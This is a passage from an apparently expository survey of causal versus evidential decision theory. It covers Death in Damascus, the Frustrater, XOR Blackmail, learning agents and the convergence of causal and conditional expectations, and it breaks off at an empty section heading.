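EDT does better than CDT only in the third case, which is the one Ahmed needs. Lu doubts that Death could be in this position, since simulating the agent's reasoning would reveal the tie but not how the agent breaks it. That doubt is reasonable for some agents, but if the agent is a deterministic program, a copy of it would reproduce the tie-break too.

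Lu also disputes the intuition that one should pay to randomise. A penalty taker has good reason to randomise against a goalkeeper who reads the kicker's movements, but Lu thinks randomising achieves nothing against a goalkeeper who has already chosen a side and closed his eyes. Lu thinks the same is true of Death, who has already chosen his city.

Schwarz argues that even in the third case CDT does not recommend staying undecided. An agent that knows Death has foreseen its tie-break is certain to die if it remains undecided, so any definite choice looks better. But each definite choice looks worse than some alternative once the agent settles on it, so CDT permits none of the options. Schwarz finds this "a little awkward" and suggests ranking the unstable choices by their expected utility, in which case tossing the coin comes first. Under the same ranking, the buyer in the Adversarial Offer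 would keep its money, since that is worth $0 and buying is worth −$0.25. CDT can therefore avoid both losses, but only with an extra rule.

### Forty dollars for certain

In the Frustrater, a case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, an agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that contain $100 between them. A reliable predictor has put the $100 in box B if it expected the agent to take box A, and in box A if it expected the agent to take box B. If it expected the agent to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. The boxes' causal expected values always add up to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more and CDT never recommends the envelope. Yet an agent that takes a box nearly always finds it empty.

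Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, adds an earlier choice between two rooms. In Room 1 the agent receives $35, and in Room 2 it faces the Frustrater. A CDT agent that knows how it will choose expects almost nothing from Room 2, so it takes the $35. This violates Spencer's Guaranteed Principle, which says that a rational agent prefers to face one decision rather than another if it knows that some option in the first will pay a particular amount and every option in the second pays the same smaller amount. Spencer thinks the CDT agent is right to avoid Room 2, given what it would do there, but wrong to be disposed to take a box.

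Spencer does not think that losing money over a series of choices proves an agent irrational. He describes a small version of Newcomb's problem, adapted from Ahmed, in which the agent then bets on whether the prediction was correct. One sequence of choices is certain to gain $25, but CDT can lead the agent through another that is certain to lose $15. Spencer compares the agent's earlier and later selves to two players in a prisoner's dilemma who each choose rationally given their own probabilities. Neal argues that nobody could set up Ahmed's original version without simulating the agent's thoughts.

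This excuse does not work for the two rooms, because the earlier and later selves both value taking a box at about $50. It also fails in Oesterheld and Conitzer's second scenario. The CDT agent values the plan of buying a particular box at about $0.50 on both Monday and Tuesday, yet on Monday it pays to prevent itself from buying one.

The best reply to Spencer is that a CDT agent may be averse to risk. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, uses a theory by Lara Buchak that gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. In one of Solomon's examples, the weight is the square of the probability. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor expected the envelope and a 25% chance for each box. A box then has a 75% chance of holding at least $50 and a 25% chance of holding $100, so the agent values it at

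$50 × 0.75² + $50 × 0.25² = $31.25

The agent prefers the $40 envelope. If it expects to take the envelope, it also prefers Room 2 to Room 1. With a 90% accurate predictor, the agent ends deliberation about 85% likely to take the envelope.

Solomon acknowledges that risk aversion makes no difference in "Dicing with Death", where the coin is as risky as either city. Risk aversion also gives little protection in the Adversarial Offer. With the same weights, and the seller's errors split evenly between the two wrong predictions, the buyer would finish deliberating still about 95% likely to buy a box.

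### Losses and unequal expectations

The Adversarial Offer shows how these losses are related to Demski's theorem. Suppose the buyer and seller both know that the buyer is equally likely to take either box, but the seller can't foresee which one. Taking box 1 then gives the buyer no evidence about the contents, so each box has an expected value of $0.50 under both theories, and the buyer makes a profit. If the seller can partly foresee the tie-break, the conditional expectation falls to −$0.25 while the causal expectation stays at $0.50. Implementability also fails in this case, because something besides the buyer's strategy is connected with its action.

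The buyer therefore loses money only when its causal and evidential expectations differ. Demski's law of logical causality would require it to treat the seller's prediction as an effect of its choice. Its causal expectation for each box would then also be −$0.25, so it would buy neither. The case counts against physical CDT but not against the broader kind of CDT in the convergence thesis.

The expectations need not be equal for the buyer to avoid a loss on this offer. A buyer that valued each box at −$0.01 would refuse it and lose nothing, although the conditional expectation is −$0.25. The seller could then cut the price to $0.90. The buyer would now expect to gain $0.09 from a box but would lose $0.15 on average. By trying different prices, a seller may be able to exploit an agent that overvalues an option it is willing to buy.

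But she can't extract money this way from an agent that undervalues an option, because the agent won't buy. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, a CDT agent that is sure it will two-box puts a low value on one-boxing. It misses the chance of a million dollars as a result, but it doesn't pay anyone. Demski's bookmaker can exploit an agent that either overvalues or undervalues an action, as long as the agent gives that action some probability.

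An agent can also avoid these losses without adopting EDT. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares treat Ahmed's case as a reason to adopt functional decision theory, because they think CDT considers too few of the ways the world might depend on the agent's choice.

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe an alternative that stays closer to CDT. A buyer could use several probability distributions, including one in which box 1 is probably empty and another in which box 2 probably is. If the buyer judges each option by the distribution that is worst for that option, neither box seems worth $1 and the buyer keeps its money. The same agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is better by $1,000 under every distribution.

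## Does learning push causal expectations towards conditional ones?

An agent that faces the same decision many times can compare what it expected from each action with what it received. Demski argued that this experience should make its causal expectations match its conditional ones, even if nobody offers it a bet. Work on other learning agents partly supports him, but what an agent learns to do also depends on what it assigns values to and what a predictor can see.

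### Supposing something true

Demski took the one clear requirement on counterfactuals to be that supposing something true should return the actual world. For example, supposing that 2 + 2 = 4 should leave mathematics as it is, though it is hard to say what would follow if 2 + 2 were 3. So if an agent fully understands its decision problem, its expectation for the action it actually takes must be correct.

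A learner does not fully understand its problem, so some of its early expectations will be wrong. Demski wanted more than good average performance across the situations the learner's initial beliefs allow, because an agent that meets only that standard might never learn the right counterfactuals for its actual situation. Logical inductors also have no initial beliefs that could be used in place of the true problem.

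He proposed that nobody should be able to correct an agent's counterfactuals systematically. The proposal is modeled on logical induction, where no efficient trader can profit without limit from the prices. Suppose an agent always expects 5 from an action and always receives 3 when it takes it. The efficient rule "subtract 2" would improve its expectations, so the agent violates the principle. The principle does not force an agent to open the scary door, because an agent that never opens it makes no errors that experience could reveal.

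### The collapse lemma

Allan Gibbard and William Harper had proved a related result in their classic 1978 statement of CDT. They calculated expected utility from the probabilities of counterfactuals such as "if I did a, s would happen". Call this counterfactual C. Their result relies on the same requirement as Demski's principle: if the agent does a, then C is true exactly when s is true. The probability of C, given that the agent does a, is therefore:

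P(C | A = a) = P(C and A = a) / P(A = a) = P(s and A = a) / P(A = a) = P(s | A = a)

Fusco's *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* applies this lemma to Egan's case of the despot. With the earlier figures, the agent's probability for "if I shot, I would hit" starts at 0.8, which is the figure CDT uses. If the agent learns that it is shooting, this probability falls to one third, which is the conditional probability of a hit given that it shoots and therefore the figure EDT uses.

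David Lewis objected to a stronger principle that Gibbard and Harper also used, which says that for any action, either it is true that s would result or it is true that s would not. For a fair coin that nobody has tossed, neither "it would have landed heads" nor "it would have landed tails" seems true. Lewis preferred counterfactuals about chances, such as "if I tossed it, the chance of heads would be 0.5". Fusco proved that the collapse occurs for these counterfactuals too.

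The lemma does not imply that an agent should use the updated probabilities before it acts. Causalists can answer that doing so is the same evidential reasoning they reject in Newcomb's problem. Fusco prefers to deny that agents should revise their beliefs about chance counterfactuals by conditioning. On this view, someone who is certain that an act would give an outcome a 10% chance should assign the outcome a probability of 10% after performing the act, whatever their conditional probability was.

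Fusco's reply is easier to accept for a single choice than for a repeated one. If the choice is repeated and the outcome follows the act 60% of the time, an agent that keeps assigning the outcome a probability of 10% makes the kind of error that Demski's principle forbids.

### A penny game with a visible move

Demski's example is an unfair game of matching pennies. The agent gets 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match, but the opponent sees the agent's coin before playing and always matches it, so the agent always gets 0.

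Suppose the agent learns by reviewing past rounds and calculating the payoff each coin would have earned against the coin the opponent actually showed. The coin the agent did not play would always have won. If the agent plays heads with probability p, the causal expectation is 1 − p for heads and p for tails. p converges to 1/2, as in the earlier game against an opponent that used the agent's own inductor.

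| Rounds in which the agent | What heads would have paid | What tails would have paid |
|---|---|---|
| Plays heads | 0 | 1 |
| Plays tails | 1 | 0 |
| Plays either (average) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the agent can also sit out each round for a guaranteed 1/4, the CDT learner expects 1/2 from either coin, so it keeps playing and gets nothing. Over 1,000 rounds it gives up 250. An EDT agent that understands the game expects 0 from whichever coin it plays, so it takes the 1/4. The CDT learner can also calculate these conditional expectations, but it does not use them to choose.

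Death in Damascus has the same structure. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) shows that if survival is worth 10 and Death almost always predicts the agent's choice correctly, the causal expectation of going to each city is about 10 × (1 − the probability of going there).

### Is the game unfair, or are the counterfactuals wrong?

Eisenstat tends to call such games unfair, because the payoffs depend on the agent's actual move in a way that makes it impossible to do well. Demski instead blamed the counterfactuals, arguing that if the opponent can see the agent's coin, the agent will get 0 however it plays, and a good account of counterfactuals should imply this.

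When heads and tails are the only options, every agent gets 0, so it matters little which agent is right. A third option that guarantees 1/4 makes the excuse that the game is unfair much weaker, since an agent with better expectations could collect that amount every round.

This is also a poor test of physical CDT because the opponent sees the agent's coin before replying, so the reply is an ordinary physical effect of the agent's move. Physical CDT should therefore value both coins at 0 and take the 1/4. The dispute is more serious if the opponent predicts the move beforehand, because physical CDT then holds the prediction fixed.

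In that version, a defender of physical CDT can point to the bottom row of the table, which shows that heads would have paid 1/2 on average over all rounds, just as the agent expected. The agent's expectation for heads is too high only in the rounds when it plays heads. Demski's principle tests the expectation against those rounds alone, which amounts to conditioning on the action, so the defender can object that the principle assumes what it is meant to support. But the agent receives the payoff for heads only in those rounds, so Demski's standard is the right one if expectations are meant to predict what the agent will get.

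Appel's *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* discusses a related problem that shows how hard it is to define fairness. A predictor works out which of two boxes an agent with a particular decision theory would take, and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is shiny and is itself worth $10. The targeted agent never finds the $1,000, while agents with other theories can work out where it is. Yet the problem seems fair, because anyone who takes the same box gets the same payoff.

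If the targeted agent learns as the penny player does, it settles where both boxes seem to be worth $505 and earns about $5 a round. Appel's remedy is to change the comparison so that the predictor targets whoever is choosing, in which case nobody gets more than $10.

### Agents that endorse their own future choices

Eisenstat proved that, under certain conditions, an agent built on a logical inductor comes to trust its own later decisions. Each day the agent takes one of two actions, and its utility is a fixed function of the whole sequence of actions. It evaluates an action by substituting it into this function, as CDT would. In the long run, the agent does not expect to gain by replacing its own choices for a fixed number of days with any list of actions that a fast program could write in advance.

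The main assumption is that the value of "I take some action" matches the value of the particular action the agent takes. If the agent's best action is worth 0.7, it must expect 0.7 before it has worked out which action that is. This must hold even if someone has altered a limited number of its past actions. The penny game violates the assumption because playing some coin is worth 0, while each particular coin seems to be worth 1/2.

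If causal and conditional expectations are equal, the main part of this assumption holds. The value of taking some action or other is the average of the conditional expectations, weighted by the probability of each action. If these equal the causal expectations, all the actions the agent thinks it might take must have nearly the same value, because otherwise it could tell which was best and would know what it was about to do. The average is therefore close to the value of the action it takes.

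Causal and conditional expectations need not be equal for the assumption to hold, though. An agent that can predict its own action satisfies the assumption however it values the other actions. In Newcomb's problem, Eisenstat's agent learns to two-box, and once it predicts this, it expects the payoff from two-boxing, regardless of what one-boxing would be evidence of.

The differences could also cancel out. Suppose an agent is equally likely to take either of two actions, which both have causal expectations of 5 but have conditional expectations of 4 and 6. The conditional expectations average 5, as the assumption requires, though neither matches the causal expectation for its action. Demski found this possibility odd but had no strong argument against it. He thought designers could build agents with equal causal and conditional expectations but could not guarantee that an agent would predict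 itself. For example, someone might pay the agent more the less it had expected its own action.

Eisenstat's theorem compares sequences of actions, so it does not show that an agent would leave its own code alone. Appel's *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* addresses this with an agent that chooses a successor program along with each action. ("Tiling" means that a property repeats from one version of the agent to the next.) Appel argued that an agent that maximises conditional expected utility will keep choosing successors that do the same, given four assumptions:

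- The value of "I take some action" equals the value of the action taken.
- Learning that the agent takes an action is not bad news about what that action yields.
- The agent can work out what any rival program would do next, so it can copy the move without adopting the program.
- The agent trusts its own future expectations, even conditional on what it will do.

Appel noted that CDT fails the first assumption in matching pennies against a predictor, while EDT satisfies it. The proof also requires exact equalities, which logical inductors reach only in the limit. The proof fails if the agent explores, because an exploring agent does not always take the best action, but without exploration the conditional expectations may be nonsense. A commenter challenged the fourth assumption, and Appel became less confident about it.

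*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches newer results for updateless agents. These agents use only conditional expectations, so they have no separate causal expectations to compare with these. One theorem covers agents that choose each action separately, and it assumes that no choice looks best merely because the agent expects to make other bad choices.

To see what this assumption excludes, suppose an agent presses a red or a green button twice and loses its memory in between. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other press to be red, it presses red. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that their argument relies too heavily on the assumption, which comes close to assuming that the agent already trusts its own choices.

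### Choosing between models of the environment

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) uses the equality to help an agent choose between models of its situation. The agent has a finite list of models, each describing how the result depends on the agent's choice. It rejects any model whose predictions about the agent's behaviour and its results keep failing. From the rest, it picks the model that predicts the highest payoff and takes the best action according to that model.

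This optimism replaces exploration, because the agent acts on models that predict too much reward and eventually rejects them. With an infinite list of models it would be disastrous, because an agent that got an electric shock every time it pressed a button could always find another model in which the next press brought endless rewards.

The first test is too weak for a game of Chicken between identical agents. Changing the agent's move also changes its opponent's move in one model, but not in the other. Both models correctly predict what happens when the agent makes the move it actually chooses, so both pass. But the second model makes going straight look attractive whenever the opponent is likely to swerve, so both agents sometimes go straight and crash into each other.

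In *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, Appel added a second test. The agent calculates what a model predicts when the best action is substituted into it, and what the model predicts if the agent itself chooses that action. The difference, multiplied by the probability of using the model, must shrink to zero. The misleading model of Chicken fails because it predicts a higher payoff when going straight is substituted in than when the agent itself chooses to go straight.

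Appel proved that if the agent uses both tests, its average shortfall per round relative to an agent that always uses the true model shrinks to zero. This requires that the true model is on the list and passes both tests, and that the agent learns to estimate its payoffs accurately. Passing the second test is a substantial condition, since a physically accurate model of a predictor may fail it. Appel observed that the known small examples also have an equally accurate model that passes, in which the agent's choice influences the other player. The theorem therefore supports convergence for logical CDT, but gives no guarantee for an agent whose only accurate model is the physical one.

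### Which policies can a value learner settle on?

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied a more common kind of learner, which estimates the payoff of each action from experience and more and more often takes the action with the highest estimate. The environment can respond both to the learner's action and to its policy, which is the probability with which it takes each action.

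One practical example is a self-driving car. If the car chose a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, other drivers would not know which to expect, and careful driving might turn out better. But if drivers knew that the car was always careful, they might cut in front of it more often, which the random trial would not reveal.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, p is the agent's probability of one-boxing. One-boxing pays 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing for every value of p. But the agent's average payoff is

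p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

so the best policy is always to one-box, for a payoff of 10. Bell and colleagues proved that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it comes to take only the actions it rates highest, it can converge only to a ratifiable policy. The only ratifiable policy here is always to two-box, which earns 5.

This learner averages the payoffs that follow each action and never calculates an intervention. Its estimates are therefore conditional expectations, yet it makes CDT's choice. As in Demski's theorem, causal and conditional expectations match because the predictor knows the policy but cannot foresee the random draw. If the predictor foresaw the action, one-boxing would always yield 10 and two-boxing 5, so the same learner would one-box. LIEDT and LICDT follow the same pattern.

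A learner that assigned values to whole policies would one-box in both versions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes their result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. Its agent chooses the policy whose lowest expected payoff over a set of possibilities is highest, much like Oesterheld and Conitzer's cautious buyer. This may help an agent earn more, but it replaces the comparison between actions that the convergence thesis depends on.

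A learner may also never converge to a fixed policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the action it currently rates highest cannot converge to this policy, but one that shifts its probabilities more gradually sometimes can. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, such learners reliably came to choose Aleppo two thirds of the time if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

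But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem in which gradual learners almost surely never converge, even though a ratifiable policy exists. In rock-paper-scissors with a penalty of 10 for losing and a prize of 1 for winning, simulated learners that usually chose the move they currently rated highest kept switching moves, in longer and longer cycles.

Other problems, such as coordination games, have several ratifiable policies. In these problems, as in Skyrms's example, two learners could each have causal expectations that match their conditional ones but still learn different behaviour.

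### Learning without counterfactual payoffs

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the question of what reward the untaken options would have produced. In their theory, an agent chooses an option each round and estimates the reward it will receive. It does this using a set of competing hypotheses, each of which specifies an option to choose and a reward to expect from it.

A rational agent must meet two requirements. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing the actions that hypothesis recommends. It may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

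They apply this to a simplified version of the Adversarial Offer, which closely resembles the penny game with a sure option. One option pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise, so an agent that takes it always gets nothing. A hypothesis that recommends the first option and promises 1/2 is always right, so the agent can reject it only a finite number of times. After that, the agent must estimate its own reward at 1/2 or more. To avoid overestimating, it must also earn 1/2 on average, which requires taking the first option almost every time.

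More generally, if a fast program can identify an option that guarantees some payoff, the agent will eventually earn at least that much on average. It therefore learns to one-box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is always right, because one-boxing guarantees the million dollars. Oesterheld and colleagues write that their agents generally choose as EDT recommends in such problems. Two of these agents can also learn to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, though the theory does not require them to.

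Theories of repeated choice usually require low regret, the difference between what an agent earned and what it could have earned by choosing differently. In the simplified offer, an agent that always takes the sure 1/2 has a regret of 1/2 each round because the other option would have paid 1, yet it would earn nothing if it switched to that option. An agent can keep its regret low by randomising if nothing in the environment can predict the draw. Oesterheld and colleagues think it implausible to require low regret, since minimising regret can mean minimising the rewards the agent actually gets.

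Their theory is good evidence that an agent can learn to choose well without causal expectations, but weaker evidence that causal expectations would converge to conditional ones, because its agents have no causal expectations. Its only standard for evaluating agents is the reward they receive, and a defender of physical CDT could dispute that standard in the penny game.

### Actions the agent no longer takes

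Learning cannot correct expectations about actions that an agent does not take, as Garrabrant's example of the agent that never takes the $10 illustrates. The theorem about value learners becomes much weaker if they stop exploring. The actions a learner still takes must be equally good, but the actions it doesn't take may be better. Always one-boxing and always two-boxing both meet this weaker condition. Appel's second test has the same gap, because a model that the agent never uses passes no matter how large the difference in its predictions is.

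Taylor's conditional oracles can supply conditional expectations for untaken actions, but Demski asked why causal expectations should match them. One could require every CDT agent to be the limit of CDT agents that take each action at least occasionally. If learning made the two expectations equal for those agents, they would also be equal in the limit. Demski thought this might work if there were a reason for the requirement, but he did not offer one. Without it, an agent that always takes a guaranteed 1/4 could believe that it would lose 100 by playing heads, and it would never receive a payoff that proved it wrong.

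## In which decision problems do the theories still disagree?

The two theories can disagree even for an agent that explores and knows its own strategy, if something in its environment can predict the random draw that determines its action. Death in Damascus is the simplest remaining case, and logical CDT resolves it. XOR Blackmail is harder to reconcile with the convergence thesis, because EDT seems to give the wrong answer. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, one of the conditional expectations does not exist.

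### Death in Damascus

*Functional Decision Theory* gives a version of Death in Damascus in which survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. Death is a perfect predictor and has already written down the city where he will look for the agent. An EDT agent expects to die whichever city it chooses, so it values staying in Damascus at $0 and fleeing at −$1,000, and it stays.

Physical CDT holds Death's location fixed. Let p be the probability that the agent stays, which is also its probability that Death will be in Damascus. Then:

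cdt(stay) = (1 − p) × $1,000,000

cdt(flee) = p × $1,000,000 − $1,000

The only ratifiable strategy is to stay with probability 50.05% and otherwise flee, because staying and fleeing then have equal expected value. The agent values each option at $499,500, although it knows that it will die in whichever city it chooses. It wastes about $500 on travel on average.

The agent does not benefit from knowing its own strategy, because Death foresees the draw as well. Logical CDT helps because Death's prediction and the agent's action depend on the same computation. A logical CDT agent therefore expects Death to be in whichever city it chooses, so it stays in Damascus.

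If Death is a slightly less reliable predictor, the theories can recommend nearly the same strategy while valuing the cities very differently. Suppose he foresees 90% of the draws and otherwise picks a city at random with the same probabilities as the agent. An EDT agent that knows its strategy now randomises too, staying 50.5% of the time, and values each city at $49,500. The CDT agent still stays 50.05% of the time and values each city at $499,500. EDT recommends always staying only if Death foresees at least 99.9% of the draws.

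*Cheating Death in Damascus* adds an option that CDT never recommends. Immortality is now worth $1,000 and travel to Aleppo is free. The agent can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus, where anyone who dies gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501.

| Agent goes to | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damascus | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Aleppo | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
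| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Each city is better than Olympus wherever Death is, so physical CDT rules out climbing Olympus however long the agent deliberates. But Death always goes where the agent goes, so the agent gets nothing in either city and $500 on Olympus, and EDT and functional decision theory therefore recommend climbing.

### XOR Blackmail

*Functional Decision Theory* credits XOR Blackmail to Soares and Fallenstein. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites. A blackmailer, who is honest and predicts perfectly, finds out whether the rumour is true. She then sends a letter asking for money if exactly one of two things holds: the house has termites, or the homeowner would pay on receiving the letter. ("XOR" is the logical operation "exactly one of these".)

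In Demski's version, a disaster has probability 0.01 and costs 2, and the blackmailer asks for 1.

| | Disaster (1% of rounds) | No disaster (99% of rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would pay | No letter, −2 | Letter, −1 |
| Agent would refuse | Letter, −2 | No letter, 0 |

Once the letter has arrived, paying proves that there is no disaster, and refusing proves that there is one. EDT therefore values paying at −1 and refusing at −2, and recommends paying. Under physical CDT, paying cannot change whether the disaster has happened. If q is the probability of disaster given the letter, paying is worth −1 − 2q and refusing is worth −2q, so refusing is better by 1 for every value of q.

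Over all rounds, the average results are:

Payers: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−2) = −1.01

Refusers: 0.01 × (−2) = −0.02

Disasters are equally common for both. All that payers get for their money is that their letters arrive when there is no disaster.

Payers receive a letter in 99% of rounds and refusers in only 1%. A defender of EDT can point out that among agents who receive one, payers lose 1 and refusers lose 2, but this compares the payers' good rounds with the refusers' bad ones. According to Schwarz, supporters of functional decision theory judge a whole pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. That standard favours one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but refusing here.

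### Why knowing one's policy does not help

Demski at first could not draw a causal network for this problem, because the letter seemed to be both a cause and an effect of the action. In *XOR Blackmail & Causality*, he solved this by separating the action from the fact of what the agent would do if it saw the letter:

- A′ is whether the agent would pay on seeing the letter. It has no parents.
- The disaster has no parents.
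- The letter has A′ and the disaster as parents, and arrives if exactly one of them is true.
- The action A has A′ and the letter as parents. It matches A′ if the letter arrives, and otherwise the agent pays nothing.
- The utility U has the action and the disaster as parents.

A reader noted that an earlier state of the agent, which the blackmailer has studied, could replace A′. Demski agreed that the network would have the same structure.

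A′ and the disaster are independent until the agent sees the letter, which is an effect of both. Seeing it makes each evidence about the other, just as learning that exactly one of two coins landed heads makes each coin evidence about the other, although neither affects the other. The action is evidence about the disaster because the agent has observed this common effect, whereas in Newcomb's problem the action is evidence about the prediction because they have a common cause.

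Suppose the agent knows that it refuses except for a 1% chance of exploring, and that the blackmailer foresees the exploration. A disaster brings a letter in 0.99% of rounds (0.01 × 0.99), and exploration brings one in another 0.99% (0.99 × 0.01). When a letter arrives, the agent therefore thinks that a disaster is 50% likely. It also thinks it is 50% likely to pay, although its strategy gives paying a probability of only 1%. Its expectations are:

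| | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional (EDT) | −1 | −2 |
| Causal (CDT) | −2 | −1 |

The agent knows its strategy exactly, but the theories rank its options in opposite orders. Implementability fails because the letter depends on both the strategy and the draw.

*Functional Decision Theory* concludes that neither the tickle defence nor ratifiability prevents an EDT agent from paying. The agent refuses only if it is already certain that it will refuse, because edt(pay) is then undefined. The paper objects that a theory gives little guidance if it works only after someone else has found the right action and convinced the agent that it will take it.

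The law of logical causality also gives the wrong answer. After the letter arrives, learning of a disaster would lower the agent's probability of paying from 50% to 0. The agent must therefore treat the disaster as an effect of its action, so CDT recommends paying too. The theories agree, but only because the agent falsely believes that paying blackmailers can prevent disasters.

### Logical-induction agents that receive the letter

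LICDT, which judges actions by the results of its explorations, pays as well. Demski's proof runs as follows:

1. If the letter has arrived and LICDT explores by paying, there is no disaster, so its utility is −1.
2. If the letter has arrived and LICDT explores by refusing, there is a disaster, so its utility is −2.
3. Both kinds of round keep occurring, so the inductor's expectations approach −1 for paying and −2 for refusing.
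4. From some day on, LICDT therefore pays whenever it receives a letter and is not exploring.

LIEDT learns the same values and also pays. The two agents agree, but each loses about 1 per round on average, when it could have lost about 0.02.

Causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay if the blackmailer cannot predict them better than they predict themselves. Suppose she knows only which action the agent's strategy favours. An agent whose strategy favours refusing then receives a letter only when there is a disaster, so refusing is worth −2 and paying is worth −3. The network theorem applies, and both theories recommend refusing.

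This agreement can fail even if the blackmailer foresees only a few of the draws. Suppose she foresees a fraction r of them and otherwise expects the agent to follow its lean. If an EDT agent that leans towards refusing receives a letter and explores by paying, the blackmailer has probably foreseen the draw, and there is probably no disaster. Once r exceeds 0.01, this makes paying look better than refusing. But a lean towards paying is stable only if r exceeds 0.99. When r is between these two values, an EDT agent has reason to abandon whichever lean it has.

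Demski later noticed that a different exploration rule makes such agents refuse to pay, but for what he considered a terrible reason. Suppose an agent must do something else whenever it is more than 95% sure of its action, and disasters happen once in 10,000 rounds. If the agent would pay in 5% of rounds, nearly all of its letters would come from those rounds. It would learn to be about 99.8% sure of paying whenever a letter arrived, so the rule would make it refuse. The agent can therefore pay at most about 19 times for every disaster, or in about 0.2% of rounds.

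In most rounds, the blackmailer works out that the agent would refuse to pay, so she sends no letter and the agent keeps its money. But the agent would refuse only because it would be too sure that it was going to pay, not because it has learned that paying is pointless. It still pays in response to about 95% of the letters it receives.

### Accurate forecasts and different actions

XOR Blackmail also shows how both theories can make accurate forecasts and still recommend different actions. Once exploration has become negligible, the expectations of an agent that has received a letter are close to these:

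| Agent's usual action | cdt(pay) | edt(pay) | cdt(refuse) | edt(refuse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | −3 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Pay | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

A CDT agent that always refuses receives letters only when there is a disaster, so it correctly expects −2. An EDT agent that always pays correctly expects −1. Only the payer expects no disaster, although Demski wrote that both agents do. For each agent, the causal and conditional expectations match for the action it takes and differ by 2 for the other action. Experience cannot correct the difference, because the agent never takes the other action.

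The betting argument does not help either. Under CDT, refusing is better by 1 whatever the agent believes, so the agent is never undecided. It can assign a positive probability to paying only by exploring, and in that case Mennen's objection to the betting argument succeeds.

In a note added to *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, the post that contains the network theorem, Demski called XOR Blackmail a "counterexample-in-spirit". It violates one of the theorem's assumptions, so it does not refute the theorem. But Demski could not dismiss it as unfair, because he thought the intuition that paying has no influence on the disaster might have a better basis than wishful thinking, though he did not know what that basis was.

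The agent could experiment with policies instead of actions. If it pays every letter for 10,000 rounds and refuses every letter for the next 10,000, it will find about 100 disasters in each period. It can learn from this that its policy has no effect on disasters, as long as it also counts the rounds without letters. Demski later suggested something similar in *CDT=EDT=UDT*. An agent can simulate itself to work out what it would have done on seeing something, which is a mathematical fact, and then observe what happened in the real world. He had not yet turned this into a working algorithm.

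### Is the problem really about updating?

By October 2018, Demski thought that XOR Blackmail should not count as a counterexample, because it should be solved by updateless reasoning, which means following the policy that seemed best before the letter arrived. He compared it to counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for money if it lands one way. If it lands the other way, the predictor gives the agent a larger sum, but only if the agent would have paid when asked.

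In both problems, the agent's results depend on how it would respond to an observation that it may never make. A predictor might predict this response by showing a copy of the agent a fake letter. In Newcomb's problem, the copy sees just what the agent sees. Demski's intuition was that, except in problems that require updateless reasoning, rational CDT agents will come to act as EDT recommends.

There are good reasons to treat these problems separately. In XOR Blackmail, the agent's policy is not evidence about the disaster before any letter arrives, so both theories value a policy of refusing at −0.02 and one of paying at −1.01. A comment under *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist* also groups repeated XOR Blackmail with repeated counterfactual mugging, because neither fits the causal structure that standard theories of learning agents assume.

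The argument works fairly well for logical CDT. The letter depends on the output of the agent's program, so an agent that imagines changing the output must decide whether to hold the letter's arrival fixed. If it does, supposing that the output is "pay" implies that there is no disaster, so it pays, as an EDT agent would. If it instead evaluates each output from the time before the letter arrived, it refuses, as does an EDT agent that chooses its policy at that time. The two theories therefore agree if they treat the letter the same way. Functional decision theory does not update on the letter, so it recommends refusing.

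The argument is weaker for physical CDT, which takes the letter fully into account and still recommends refusing. An agent can therefore get this problem right without updateless reasoning. CDT and EDT also agree on some problems that do call for updateless reasoning. In an example from *Functional Decision Theory*, a blackmailer starts a program that will publish a damaging secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the victim, unless the victim pays $1,000. She starts it only if she expects the victim to pay. An agent with a policy of refusing would never receive this threat, but once the program is running, CDT and EDT both recommend paying.

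Demski suggested instead that the agent doubt its senses. If the blackmailer predicts by simulation, she must show the simulated agent a letter in every round, whether or not she sends a real one. An agent that thinks it may be in the simulation can then treat the letter as no evidence about the disaster, provided it does not give extra weight to rounds that contain more copies of itself. An EDT agent that reasons this way refuses to pay. This is only a partial solution, because refusing seems equally sensible when the blackmailer predicts by studying the agent's code or past behaviour without simulating it.

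In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski stopped treating updatelessness as a separate problem. He had kept his account of counterfactuals simple by blaming every bad result on the lack of updateless reasoning, which he now thought was very likely wrong. He also thought that if the objection to CDT was dynamic inconsistency, it supported updateless decision theory more directly than it supported agreement between CDT and EDT.

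### Two full boxes

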